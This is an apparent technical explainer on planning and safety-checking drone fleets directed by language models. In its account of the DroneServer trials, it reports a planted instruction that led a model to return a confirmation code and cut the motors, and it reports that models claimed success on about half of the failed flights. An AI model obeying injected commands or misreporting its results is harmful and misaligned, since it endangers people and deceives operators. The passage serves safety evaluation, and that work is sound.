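If there are more requests than drones, some drones need routes with several stops. The flight time to a stop then depends on the stop before it, so a fixed table of minutes for each drone and request is no longer enough. Mathematicians call this the vehicle routing problem. Finding the best routes takes too long for large cases, so programs usually look for good ones instead.

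UAV-SwarmAgent, the reconnaissance system of Sautenkov and colleagues, uses a simple rule to split its routes. Its model first marks up to 15 points on the map. A building or vehicle gets one point at its centre, while a lake or forest gets several spread evenly. The system discards an answer if several building points are evenly spaced along a straight line, which suggests the model made them up. The operator sees the points on the map before dispatch.

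A fixed tool then takes the points in order, starting with the one farthest from the base. It gives each point to the drone whose round trip would be shortest after adding it. Each drone then flies to its nearest unvisited point until it has visited them all. The mission's flight time, or makespan, is the length of the longest route divided by the speed of 6 metres per second, and the aim is to keep it low. More drones shorten the longest route, but each extra drone shortens it by less.

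The rule is quick but can go wrong. Suppose two drones share a base, with two stops to the north at 1.0 and 0.9 km and two to the east at 0.8 and 0.3 km:

| Stop | Round trip if drone 1 takes it (km) | Round trip if drone 2 takes it (km) | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, 1.0 km | 2.0 | 2.0 | Drone 1 |
| North, 0.9 km | 2.0 | 1.8 | Drone 2 |
| East, 0.8 km | 3.1 | 2.9 | Drone 2 |
| East, 0.3 km | 2.3 | 2.9 | Drone 1 |

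Each drone flies both north and east, and the longer route is 2.9 km, or about 8 minutes. If one drone took the northern stops and the other took the eastern ones, the longer route would be 2.0 km, or under 6 minutes. A second pass that tries swapping stops between drones would reach this assignment in a single swap, with almost no computation.

The fixed tool replaced the early prototype's routing code. In that prototype, one model silently rescaled the map coordinates. A test of how evenly the drones shared the work would have missed this error, because routes over the wrong part of the map can still divide the work evenly.

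Dividing the stops well among the drones cannot make up for a stop that the model left out. Five of the system's 11 failed missions failed because the model had marked no point near the incident.

Another common method builds routes by insertion. *A Heterogeneous Dual-Network Framework for Emergency Delivery UAVs* (2026) sorts deliveries by urgency, tries each one at every position in every drone's route, and keeps the most efficient position that meets the time limits. If one delivery fits nowhere, the program stops and reports that the whole set is infeasible, so none of the deliveries are assigned.

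### Letting the model allocate directly

In the simplest system, the planner assigns a drone to each job without using a solver. It can account for considerations that nobody has quantified, such as "do the roof first, the insurer is waiting". With three drones, a person can also check the result in a few seconds.

*Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) argues for this approach. Plain prompting gave inconsistent plans and execution failures. The execution failures disappeared after the team added several stages of checking and let the model retry only the part that had failed. A later version used 94.6% less text and 86% less time than SMART-LLM, an earlier language-model planner for robot teams. Because SMART-LLM also relies on a language model, these savings do not show that the approach beats a solver.

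Language models do less well in tests against solvers. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 planning problems from ten fields, stated every rule and number, and did not let them use a solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, returned a plan that obeyed all the rules in 65% of cases. Plans that obeyed the rules averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value, depending on the model. On vehicle routing, 41.7% of answers obeyed the rules and none came within 0.1% of the best route. On assigning workers' hours to tasks, under 1% obeyed the rules. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

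A check can detect that a plan breaks a rule, but it can't produce a replacement plan. Broken rules are therefore a worse problem for a fleet than slightly long routes.

RobotFleet can assign tasks with either a solver or a language model. Gupta and colleagues compared the two in simulation with GPT-4, using three ways of breaking goals into tasks and two fleet sizes. The solver left robots idle for less of the time in four of the six comparisons. The model did better in the other two, including a run with five robots and ten goals.

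Direct allocation can also give one job to two robots, as happened in the fleet of Tuzov and colleagues. They added a fixed rule that removes the extra robot when the robot going on to the drop-off can be identified. The assignment problem above doesn't need this rule because its conditions allow only one drone per request. Those conditions would not prevent another conflict in their fleet, in which two robots carrying different loads received the same drop-off point. A second rule moved the robots' goals 1.5 metres apart. Both recorded runs without that rule finished eight of nine tasks, and all three with it finished nine, but the software also differed in other ways.

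### Letting the model rank and a solver allocate

In the next arrangement, the model rates how important each job is, and a solver assigns the jobs to drones. The victim-search study by Zhang and colleagues tests this arrangement in detail and includes a version in which the model assigns the jobs directly.

The simulation covers 7 by 7 km of wilderness, divided into 784 squares. Five hikers are missing: a parent with a seven-year-old, a couple, and an experienced 22-year-old. They set out for an overlook, and someone last saw them at a fork in the trail. The parent and child then walk to a pond, the couple to a campsite and the 22-year-old to the overlook, but the planner doesn't have this information. Ten drones leave an hour after the last sighting.

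In each search cycle, the model reads the clues, the terrain map, notes on how fast and far people walk, and all search results so far. It reasons about where each hiker could be and gives up to 50 squares a priority between 0 and 1. A program takes the ten highest-ranked squares that satisfy the energy rule and assigns drones to them so that the longest flight out is as short as possible. If the model's answer is unusable twice in a row, every passable square gets the same priority for that cycle.

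The team compared the system with six methods that use no language model. Each method had five runs of up to 40 cycles. Three of the six ignored the clues and found no hikers. One swept the map row by row, one went to the nearest least-searched square, and one updated a probability map that started out uniform. The other three were a sweep, a greedy search and a probability map that all started from the clues. They found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the five hikers on average, and none found all five in any run. The full system found all five in every run, in 3.8 cycles on average.

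In one of those runs, the drones first followed the trail towards the pond and found the family 307 seconds after the search began. The model then prioritised searching east towards the campsite, where the drones found the couple, and finally along the route to the overlook. The drones found the young hiker after about 15 minutes of searching.

The team also removed or replaced parts of the system:

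| Version | Runs completed (of 5) | Cycles | Energy per hiker found (kJ) | Invalid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 3.8 | 323 | 26.3% |
| Random matching to the same squares | 5 | 3.8 | 327 | 26.3% |
| No notes on how people move | 4 | 9.6 | 556 | 38.8% |
| Model allocates directly | 2 | 28.0 | 1,160 | 52.1% |
| No reasoning step before ranking | 1 | 26.0 | 1,854 | 33.8% |

A response is invalid if it sends a drone to an inaccessible square or assigns a priority to one. Direct allocation completed two of five runs and produced twice the share of invalid responses.

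Most of the benefit came from good priorities and from a program that removed squares the drones could not use, rather than from the solver's matching. The solver cut the longest flight out in each cycle by an average of 16.1% compared with random matching, a weak baseline. Random matching also completed all five runs, and after the drones set off it took only 42 seconds longer on average (1,103 seconds against 1,061). With the solver but without the reasoning step, the system did even worse than direct allocation.

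The results also depended on the model:

| Model | Runs completed (of 5) | Invalid responses | Computing time per cycle (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 12.5% | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 26.3% | 22 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 29.4% | 142 |
| Qwen Plus | 5 | 50.0% | 239 |
| Qwen Flash | 0 | 93.0% | 19 |

Half of Qwen Plus's responses were invalid, yet it completed every run because the program filtered out the impossible squares. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the fewest invalid responses and still failed once. Filtering can remove squares that are impossible to enter, but not plausible squares that happen to be empty.

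In a separate test, the team varied the number of drones it sent out in each cycle from three to ten. Sending ten gave the shortest search, and sending four used the least energy.

The study's five runs all used the same map, clues and destinations, and differed mainly in how the hikers wandered at the end. The results show that the method can work on one hard case, but a builder would want many more cases before trusting the ranking.

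Pokharel and Bulut's *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Lightweight Neural Policies for Multi-Agent UAV Coordination* also supports asking models for scores. They first asked a model for the complete paths of several drones covering an area. Its answers showed a rough grasp of where each drone should go, but the paths were often random or impossible to fly. When they instead asked it to score each square a drone could reach next from 0 to 100, the scores were good enough to guide the drones. The drones choose their moves one after another, so each can take account of the moves already planned. If two would collide, only those two choose again.

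The model can also formalise a request by turning it into the numbers and rules that a solver needs. *PIP-LLM* (2025) does this for robot teams, pairing a language model with a formal planning language and a solver. For the caretaker, the model would turn "look for hot spots" into a place, a required thermal camera and an estimated duration, and the solver would use these to assign the task to a drone.

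This approach can fail if the model misstates the problem. If it left out the thermal camera for R1, the solver would return the 16-minute plan, even though that plan doesn't meet the request. The model can also misstate preferences. Han and colleagues write the general dispatch problem as a weighted sum of mission time, energy, delay, risk, communication cost and loss of privacy, minus the quality of service. A model that turns "quickly, but be careful" into those weights determines how much risk is acceptable to save a minute, so the owner should set the weights, or at least see them.

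### Letting the model choose the solver

Giving each drone one job is an assignment problem, visiting a list of stops is a routing problem, and working around deadlines or charging breaks is a scheduling problem. A planner that can choose among solvers, as Han and colleagues propose for central dispatch, can handle all three. *A Generative Task Allocation Method for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a related design for simulated combat, in which one model plans and a second turns its instructions into calls to a distance calculator, a database of past cases and a simulator that tests the result.

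*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models set up a problem and find or write a solver themselves. It used 31 tasks from paid industrial projects, with the original and often incomplete client documents, and gave each of 11 models five attempts per task. The share of solutions that met every requirement ranged from 45% to 88%, and those solutions averaged 97% to 101% of the quality of the experts' solutions. The best result is well above the 65% in *ConstraintBench*, but the tasks and models were different, so the gap does not measure how much a solver helps.

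Large problems are also hard to solve quickly. In *FrontierOR* (2026), models wrote their own algorithms, and the best single attempt reached 39% of the reference solver's combined score for quality and time. Misstated rules were among the most common errors.

Using a language model to choose a solver is most useful while someone is building the system. The model can propose and write several solvers, a person can test them on past requests, and the fleet can then use a fixed one. The caretaker's three drones need only an assignment solver and a simple routing method, and a fixed rule can choose between them by counting requests and free drones. The model would still be useful for interpreting and ranking requests, where it has the clearest advantage.

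### Requests that arrive during a flight

A new request often arrives when every drone already has work. One response is to solve the whole problem again from the drones' current positions, which can find the best plan but may turn several drones round in mid-flight. When drones negotiate among themselves, a common approach is to hold them all still until they agree on a new plan. *CC-OPI* (2026) points out that this fails when part of the fleet is out of contact, because those drones never receive the signal to stop.

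A less disruptive method is to insert the new job into an existing route. *Flying over The Uncertain Nature (FORTUNE)* (2026) leaves each drone's remaining plan largely intact and tries the new job at the earliest workable position after the current task. Suppose a fence inspection would add 2 minutes to drone A's route and 6 minutes to drone B's. Drone A gets the job if its whole remaining route still satisfies the energy rule. A program can make this comparison in milliseconds.

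If the allocation program has to wait for the language model, it should read the drones' positions after the model has responded, because they may have changed during the wait. Qwen Plus took 239 seconds per cycle in the victim search, long enough for a drone at that study's cruising speed to fly 3.6 km. For small changes, inserting new jobs into the existing routes is enough until they make the routes clearly too long.

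### Priorities and competing requests

People can largely decide in advance which requests matter most. Tucson, Arizona, sends drones only to selected emergencies, including fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues, according to Cree (2026) in *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*.

In the assignment problem, a request's priority is a weight that multiplies its waiting time. Suppose R1 concerns an injured person and has a weight of five. The 16-minute plan now scores 5 × 5 + 5 + 6 = 36 and the nearest-first plan scores 5 × 4 + 9 + 6 = 35, so the solver switches to the nearest-first plan. R1 gets its drone one minute sooner, and R2 waits four minutes longer. The model shouldn't invent the weight during a flight, because it determines how many minutes of other people's waiting are worth one minute of the injured person's.

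Under strict priorities, routine requests can wait indefinitely if urgent ones keep arriving. Serving the earliest deadline first doesn't solve the problem, because it treats a scratch and a heart attack alike when their deadlines match. A simple remedy is to increase each request's weight while it waits. If a routine request starts at 1, an urgent one starts at 3 and each gains 0.1 per minute, a routine request will have the same weight as a newly arrived urgent one after 20 minutes.

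Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management*, tested weights that rose as each patient's modelled chance of survival fell. Their simulation had five drones and up to 50 patients, many of whom appeared while the drones were flying. A trained neural network chose the drones' moves without a language model, and its training also rewarded fair service. Over 4,801 deliveries, critical patients waited 70 time steps on average, urgent ones 79 and stable ones 93. In late training, the drones reached roughly 92% to 98% of patients in every class, so they served more urgent patients sooner on average without abandoning the least urgent.

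Fairness can refer to how evenly the drones share the work or to how long people wait. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination* reports a score of about 0.97 for the drones' workloads on Jain's index, which equals 1 when all shares are the same. Sharing the work evenly spreads battery wear, but the same person could still come last every day. *Design a Win-Win Strategy That Is Fair to Both Service Providers* (2024) treats the two kinds of fairness separately. For the people served, it minimises the longest relative wait, on the grounds that people accept a longer wait for a more valuable service. By that standard, a ten-minute wait is longer for one photograph than for a full roof survey.

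A language model that ranks people's requests may also respond to details that should not affect the ranking. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 written appeals for money that varied the applicant's name and the reason for the need. Models favoured ethnic minorities when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking appeals side by side. These differences were small. The reason for the need had roughly ten times the effect, and applicants who seemed to blame for their own trouble received less.

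Nobody has run this test on drone requests, but the same thing could happen if two tenants each want a leaking roof inspected and one admits to causing the leak. In a safer design, the model turns each request into the same few fields, such as place, type of job and a class from the owner's list, and leaves out the requester's name and story before the requests are ranked. Within a class, the request that has waited longest can go first.

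## Checking the plan before any drone takes off

A bad plan caught before any drone takes off only requires another call to the model. The plan check should therefore cover the whole plan at that point, including faults that appear only when a program compares one drone's lines with another's. It should also test each command again when the executor sends it, since batteries drain and drones move in the meantime.

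### Checks on one drone at a time

The quick checks should come first. *AURORA* (2026), a system that turns written descriptions into joint simulations of drones and ground vehicles, follows this order. It looks for malformed or inconsistent descriptions before it examines any routes. For the caretaker's fleet, with a height limit of 120 metres, the order could be:

| Check | Example of a line it refuses |
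|---|---|
| Format | The height is "high" instead of a number |
| Known drone | The line names drone D, which is not on the register |
| Ability | A has to lower a load but has no winch |
| Battery | B has 16 minutes left and needs 17, including the reserve |
| Height and speed | C has to climb to 400 m |
| Geofence | B's route crosses the neighbour's land |

The geofence check has to cover the whole route. On an L-shaped site, a straight line between two permitted points can leave the site and come back.

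PEACE, built by Uysal and colleagues, corrects some bad values and refuses others. It moves any height outside the permitted band to the nearest allowed value, but it cancels a command that breaches the geofence and sends the planner a failure report. Correcting heights is reasonable for one drone but risky for several. Suppose the planner keeps drones B and C apart by sending them to 130 and 145 metres. If the limit is 120 metres, the correction puts both at that height. A fleet check should refuse such a plan, or compare the drones only after making all its corrections.

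DroneServer rejects a command that breaks a rule, and its reply identifies the rule and suggests a remedy. In the routine simulated trials that Ramos Silva and Burke ran with their main group of models, the server rejected at least one command in 27 trials, and the models still completed the mission in 22 of those 27. If the checking code fails, the server blocks the command.

An emergency stop that lands the drone or flies it home is exempt from confirmation and rate limits. When position data is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement but still allows those that recover the drone.

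### Checks that only a fleet needs

The planner may give one job to two drones, as happened in the robot fleet of Tuzov and colleagues. Two drones may also have good reason to visit the same roof, so a program can't identify duplicate assignments just by comparing place names. If every line in the plan includes the number of the request it serves, the program can count the drones assigned to each request and reject any extras.

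A landing pad holds one drone at a time. The check can work out when each drone will occupy a pad and reject any plan that puts two drones on the same pad at once. Flights run late, so the executor also has to keep a pad locked until the drone on it has left. *Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a traffic program sends each drone a list of currently forbidden moves so that no two drones use the same stretch of airspace or landing site at once. The method was simulated with two and four drones.

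Another danger is that all drones may return at once, for example after a lost radio link. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, a drone by default climbs to a minimum return height, or stays where it is if it is already higher, then flies level to the nearest safe landing point. Suppose A, B and C are working at 30, 40 and 50 metres and all have a return height of 60 metres. A recall brings all three to the same height, and also to the same place if they share a nearest landing point. Giving each drone its own return height and pad avoids this. The check can also simulate a recall every ten seconds through the plan, because a drone climbing to its return height may pass through another drone's return height.

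To find crossing routes, the program has to compare each drone's route with every other drone's. A fleet of N drones has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four drones make 6 pairs and twenty make 190. A computer can make 190 comparisons quickly, but every pair flying in the same area is another chance of a conflict, so a larger fleet's plans will fail the check more often.

### Two good plans that conflict

Suppose the planner sends B to scan the boiler house and C to lower a first-aid kit at the car park. Positions are in metres east and north of the gate.

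| | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gate (0, 0) | Workshop (150, 60) |
| Destination | Boiler house (160, 120) | Car park (10, 60) |
| Height and speed | 30 m, 5 m/s | 30 m, 5 m/s |
| Flight out | 200 m, 40 s | 140 m, 28 s |

Each plan passes every check in the first table. Both drones are on the register and have the right equipment, enough battery and a route inside the fence. To compare them, the program calculates where each one is t seconds after both have reached 30 metres:

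```
B is at (4t, 3t)
C is at (150 − 5t, 60)

Required at every moment t:  distance between B and C ≥ d_min
```

The routes of drones B and C cross at (80, 60). C gets there after 14 seconds and B after 20, so they are never at the same point at the same time. But after 17 seconds B is at (68, 51) and C is at (65, 60), only 9.5 metres apart. If the minimum separation is 15 metres, the pair fails the check.

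The required distance between drones must cover anything that could put them out of their planned positions, plus the width of the airframes. If each of two drones can be 3 metres out of position, one can run a second late at 5 metres per second, and the airframes are a metre across, their centres must be planned at least 12 metres apart. Skybrush's *Safety Check panel* describes a tool for checking drone shows that reports the smallest distance between any two drones at each frame. The guide warns that the tool measures between the drones' centres and has no information about their size.

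Checking at intervals can miss a collision. Two drones flying head-on at 10 metres per second each close the gap at 20 metres per second. A program that checks once a second could find them 10 metres apart before they collide and 10 metres apart "after", and pass the plan. For straight flights at constant speed, the program can calculate the closest moment exactly:

```
r = position of B minus position of C at the start
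v = velocity of B minus velocity of C
closest moment:  t = −(r · v) / (v · v)
```

Here r is (−150, −60) and v is (9, 3), which gives 1,530 / 90 = 17 seconds.

In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026) send the result of this kind of check back to the planner. The message identifies the other robot, the place and time of the conflict and the smallest predicted distance between the two. One robot then gets a new plan and the other keeps its own. In a driving simulator, two vehicles had to visit two, five or nine points each while staying at least 7 metres apart. This became harder as the number of points grew. The models produced fewer invalid routes when their input listed which points were connected than when it gave raw coordinates. The team also tested the method with two simulated drones, but used only one drone in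 the real-world test, and no test had more than two robots.

### Ways to keep drones apart

For B and C, a program could repair the conflict without another call to the model. The options are not equally good:

| Change to the plan | Closest distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold B on its pad for 4 s | 15.8 m | 4 s |
| Hold C on its pad for 4 s | 3.2 m | 4 s, and a worse conflict |
| Hold C on its pad for 6 s | 0 m | A collision |
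| Fly C at 45 m | At least 15 m | About 15 s of extra climb and descent at 2 m/s |
| Reserve B's route until B arrives | Over 40 m | C leaves 40 s later |

Staggering starts is easy, but delaying the wrong drone makes matters worse, so the program has to repeat the pair check after every change. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) formulates the problem for whole networks of air taxi routes. A solver picks a route for each flight and an arrival time at every junction, keeps flights a safe distance apart wherever they share a junction or lane, and looks for the smallest total delay. Waiting on the ground is usually better than waiting in the air. As *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) notes, operators try to limit in-flight manoeuvres, which use energy and add to pilots' workload.

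A fixed delay has the same weakness as a fixed start time. If B waits 4 seconds and C leaves 10 seconds late, they collide. The executor should instead release B once C's reported position shows that C has passed the crossing.

Giving each drone its own height is the best default for a small fleet because it doesn't depend on timing. But 15-metre gaps between 30 and 120 metres allow only seven levels, so an eighth drone has to share one. Drones also pass through each other's levels when they climb and land. In the simulations in *Conflict-Free Four-Dimensional Path Planning for Urban Air Mobility Considering Airspace Occupations* (2021), the planning program made little use of the upper levels because climbing took so long, even though spreading flights evenly over the levels helps keep them apart.

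Reserved airspace is the simplest arrangement to check, since no other aircraft may enter the reserved volume, but it wastes space. C would wait 40 seconds to avoid a conflict that lasts only moments. A reservation can instead move with the drone. *Scalable FastMDP for Pre-departure Airspace Reservation and Strategic De-conflict* (2020) cites experiments in which moving reservations improved airspace use by 70% to 80% compared with reserving the whole corridor for the whole flight.

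Reservations are most useful between fleets, because the caretaker's plan check has no information about a delivery company's drones. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes a system in which operators publish the volumes of airspace they intend to use, and when, so that others can plan around them. The US aviation regulator now accepts outside companies as providers of this service, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*. Two delivery firms, Flytrex and Wing, shared airspace near Dallas this way for about 8,000 flights in January and February 2026 and reported no conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026).

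In a simulation of the Denver area, planning flights around each other before takeoff cut mid-air collisions by 99%, according to Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*. That result required most operators to take part and their drones to stay within the airspace they had declared.

When a drone strays from its plan, only avoidance in flight can help. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) places it last of three layers of protection, after planning before departure and keeping drones apart in the air. Ramos Silva and Burke argue that avoidance shouldn't wait for a language model. They point to a drone-to-drone system, built by Burke and other colleagues, that uses a fixed, programmed response. Many fleets have no such system. Light-show drones, for example, normally follow their programmed paths without avoiding each other, as Skybrush explains,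 so the check before take-off has to find every conflict.

For three drones, separate heights and a pair check would be enough to start with, and staggered starts can resolve the remaining conflicts. Onboard avoidance is worth adding when the drones have suitable sensors, but plans that fail the pair check should still be rejected, because a drone that swerves away from one aircraft may enter the path of another.

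### A simple program around one that nobody can prove safe

Nobody can prove that a language model will always return a safe plan, partly because there is no formal definition of a correct answer to a request in ordinary language. Aviation engineers handle such cases with run-time assurance, in which a simple program, called the monitor, checks the output of the complex one. If that output would break a limit, the system switches to a simple fallback, such as holding position or landing.

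*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that this works only if the monitor, the switch and the fallback have stronger evidence of safety than the program they guard, and the monitor has reliable inputs. The caretaker's check must therefore take positions and battery levels from the drones, and the coordinates of the north roof from a surveyed list. If the language model supplied the coordinates and got them wrong, the check would use the same wrong coordinates and miss the error.

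The method also needs a rule that a simple program can apply, such as "Stay 15 metres apart". A simple program can apply "Don't fly over a crowd" only if someone has marked the crowd on a map, because recognising a crowd from a camera takes another complex program that is just as hard to prove safe.

The fallback can be dangerous too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the requirements for a system that automatically pulls a piloted aircraft away from the ground. Under "do no harm", the recovery must not leave the aircraft uncontrollable or start if a part it relies on has failed. Under "do not interfere", it must stay inactive during landings and tell the pilot when it starts and stops. For a drone fleet, refusing a plan before take-off is safe because the drones stay on their pads, but refusing C's next command in the air could leave it hovering on B's route.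 The check should therefore include the place where C would wait.

DroneServer follows part of this pattern. The language model is the complex program, and the server's limits and geofence are the monitor. But in most cases the server only refuses a command and has no fallback to switch to. Its developers also have not carried out the formal safety assessment that the aviation standard for run-time assurance calls for.

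### What DroneServer's trials tested

Ramos Silva and Burke ran 1,070 trials and scored 1,037, of which 1,010 were in simulation and 27 used small real drones in netted cages. They discarded the other 33, mostly because a model provider's service failed or a limit the researchers had set cut the flight short. In the main part of the study, they tested eleven models on eight missions, running each model on each mission five times with ArduPilot and five times with PX4.

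The team judged each trial from records that the model could not alter: the drone's flight data, the server's log and the messages exchanged with the autopilot. The team did not count the model's own reports. The model reported success on about half of the failed flights.

In the geofence mission, which had a target 50 km away, no drone left the permitted zone. The models declined the mission in 48 of the 110 trials, and the server blocked the flight in the other 62. With an older server that has no geofence, the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials, so model refusals alone cannot replace a geofence.

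However, a point 50 km away is an easy case, and 62 refusals of much the same command are weaker evidence than refusals of 62 different commands. A target just outside the boundary, or a route that clips a corner, would be a harder test. The team did try a target 30 metres outside the fence with a real drone, and the server refused it. The fence covers only horizontal position, and height has a separate limit. Commands from another ground station don't pass through the server, but a second geofence in the autopilot would cover them.

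The checks themselves had faults. Testing revealed that the height check could have hidden a geofence breach, and the team corrected this.

The confirmation step worked less well than the fence. The team planted an instruction in the model's input telling it to cut the motors. In all ten trials, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off returned the server's one-time code and cut the motors, each time with the simulated drone on the ground. The code passes through the model, so a misled model can send it back. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but have not built one.

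Every trial flew only one aircraft, so none could have produced crossing routes, a duplicated job or two drones on one pad. The results support applying limits like DroneServer's to each drone in a fleet, but they are no evidence about checks for conflicts between drones.

### Correcting the flight paths instead

Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2025) tested many drones at once in *SwarmGPT*. Their system uses GPT-4 to design drone shows set to music, and a safety filter then adjusts the flight paths so that the drones don't collide.

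The model sets where the drones should be at each beat. For each drone, the filter looks for the smoothest path that reaches those positions on time while staying inside the arena, below the top speed and within what the motors can deliver. The path must also avoid the positions the filter last predicted for the other drones. Each drone has an ellipsoid of protected space around it, which accounts for the air its rotors push down onto drones below. The filter repeats the calculation eight times a second, so each correction can account for the previous one.

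The team simulated up to 200 drones and flew up to 20 real ones. Some of the model's designs would have caused collisions, but the filter removed them. The filter took an average of 2.9 milliseconds per drone for 10 drones and 23.1 milliseconds per drone for 200. Running the filter for 200 drones one after another would take 4.6 seconds, so a fleet of that size needs a computer that can run it for many drones at once.

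The form of the model's output also affected how many plans were usable. When the model wrote coordinates for every drone, about half of its plans for 10 drones were usable, fewer than a fifth for 50, and none for the largest groups. A plan was unusable if its format was wrong or if it sent two drones to the same point. When the model chose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, and could retry up to twice after an error report, 85% to 100% of its plans were usable, even with 200 drones. The filter also made smaller corrections to these plans, moving the paths by an average of 8 cm, compared with 23 cm for coordinates.

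These separation results are encouraging, but the real flights took place indoors, with cameras tracking the drones, and the team computed the paths in advance. The drones stayed within about 5 cm of their paths on average, whereas satellite positioning outdoors can be off by metres. The filter may also fail to find a solution if the original plan is too far from feasible.

Correction suits a show, where a few centimetres make no difference to the audience. For the caretaker's fleet, correcting a path is acceptable if the drone still reaches the right roof at a workable time, but moving the destination is unacceptable because it changes the job.

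### Faults that pass every check

If the planner confuses the north roof with the south roof, its plan can pass every check and still send drone A to the wrong place. The drone is able to make the flight, the route is inside the fence and no other drone is near. The checks compare the plan with these limits, but they don't test whether it uses the roof the caretaker meant. Zuzuárregui and Carpin consider a plan correct only if the mission matches what the user intended, so they have a second model interpret the request separately. A simpler safeguard is to show the caretaker the destinations on a map before take-off, which takes a few seconds.

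A plan can also pass a check and never reach the drones. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a 500-drone show in Orlando in December 2024. After a restart, all systems showed green except those of two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the drones the file with the final flight paths. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one seriously injured a child.

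The show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which put the geofence too close to the audience. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. If the fence turns with the flight paths, every path still lies inside it, so the geofence check passes. Before take-off, a program should therefore read the plan and fence back from each drone and compare them with the approved versions. Someone should also check the fence against a landmark on the ground.

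The check also cannot detect hazards missing from the map, so it can catch a route that crosses a cable only if someone has entered the cable in its data. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit in November 2026. Federal regulators are investigating.

Radio conditions can change after the check has finished. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) reports that almost 90 of about a thousand drones fell into the harbour during a show in Sydney in May 2026, and that the failure was blamed on radio interference. Comparing flight paths would not have predicted it. The check can still confirm that each drone carries stored instructions for losing its signal, and that these instructions don't send two drones to the same spot.

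## Choosing how many drones to send and when to add more planners

A caretaker with ten free drones doesn't have to send all of them. Each extra drone takes over some of the work, but it also has to fly to the site and back, and it gives the planner more to read, decide and write. On a short mission, extra drones can stop helping before the planner has trouble directing them.

### How much time each extra drone saves

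Sautenkov and colleagues measured this with UAV-SwarmAgent, their reconnaissance system. They simulated a search for a burning house on 30 maps, each about 1.4 km across, with one to five drones. Every fleet size searched the same maps from the same bases, so no fleet had easier maps than another. The average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 seconds with five. A short formula fits the results, where N is the number of drones:

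```
flight time = 332 + 174/N seconds
```

The drones can divide the 174 seconds among themselves, but every drone has to spend the other 332 seconds flying from the base to the search area and back. At the simulated speed of 6 metres per second, that is about 1 km each way. Even an unlimited fleet could therefore finish the flight only 1.52 times as fast as one drone. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share.

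Planning takes longer as the fleet grows, by about 6.7 seconds per drone on top of a fixed 140 seconds. Together, the two formulas give these times:

| Drones | Flight (s) | Planning (s) | Total, rounded after adding (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 506 | 147 | 653 |
| 2 | 419 | 153 | 572 |
| 3 | 390 | 160 | 550 |
| 5 | 367 | 174 | 540 |

The paper also gives sample forecasts that an operator might see before launch: 426 seconds of flight for two drones and 393 for three. These are 7 and 3 seconds above the formula's values, too little to affect the choice.

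Sautenkov and colleagues do not calculate the best number of drones, but it follows from their two formulas:

```
total = 472 + 174/N + 6.7N seconds
lowest when 174/N² = 6.7, so N = √(174/6.7) ≈ 5.1
```

Comparing whole numbers of drones gives the same result. The fifth drone saves 8.7 seconds of flight and adds 6.7 seconds of planning, while the sixth saves only 5.8 seconds of flight and adds the same planning time.

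This result is imprecise. The planning time per drone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 seconds, which puts the best number of drones at about 15, to 12.0 seconds, which puts it at about 4. The tests stopped at five drones, so anything above that is extrapolation. A different curve, in which each doubling of the fleet cuts flight time by 13%, fits the tests about equally well and puts the best number near ten. The measured planning time also includes analysing the pictures, which real drones could do while flying, so each extra drone may add less delay than the measurements suggest.

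Beyond two drones, the team found no significant difference in total time between one fleet size and the next. Three drones take only ten seconds longer than five. But if their routes were equally long, five drones would spend a combined 1,834 seconds in the air, compared with 506 for one drone. The plan check would also have to compare ten pairs of drones, compared with none for a single drone. For this mission, two drones are a sensible default, and a third is worth sending only if it has nothing else to do.

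### Jobs that need more drones

Other jobs benefit much more from a larger fleet. Sautenkov and colleagues calculated how long it would take to photograph each whole map in parallel strips. One drone would need 2,432 seconds and five would need 719, so five would be 3.4 times as fast, because drones can divide most of the flying in such a survey. One of the caretaker's drones can fly for 25 minutes and couldn't finish the 41-minute survey on a single battery, so this job needs several drones or a stop to recharge.

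An operator can estimate both parts of the formula by flying the same job with one drone and then with two:

```
part the drones can share = 2 × (time with one − time with two)
part each must fly        = time with one − part the drones can share
```

Suppose a roof survey at the factory takes 300 seconds with one drone and 180 with two. The drones can share 240 seconds of the work, but each must fly the other 60. If each extra drone adds 7 seconds of planning, adding one to a fleet of N saves time as long as 240 / (N × (N + 1)) is more than 7. This gives a fleet of six. Wind and traffic change flight times, so it is better to repeat both flights several times and use the averages.

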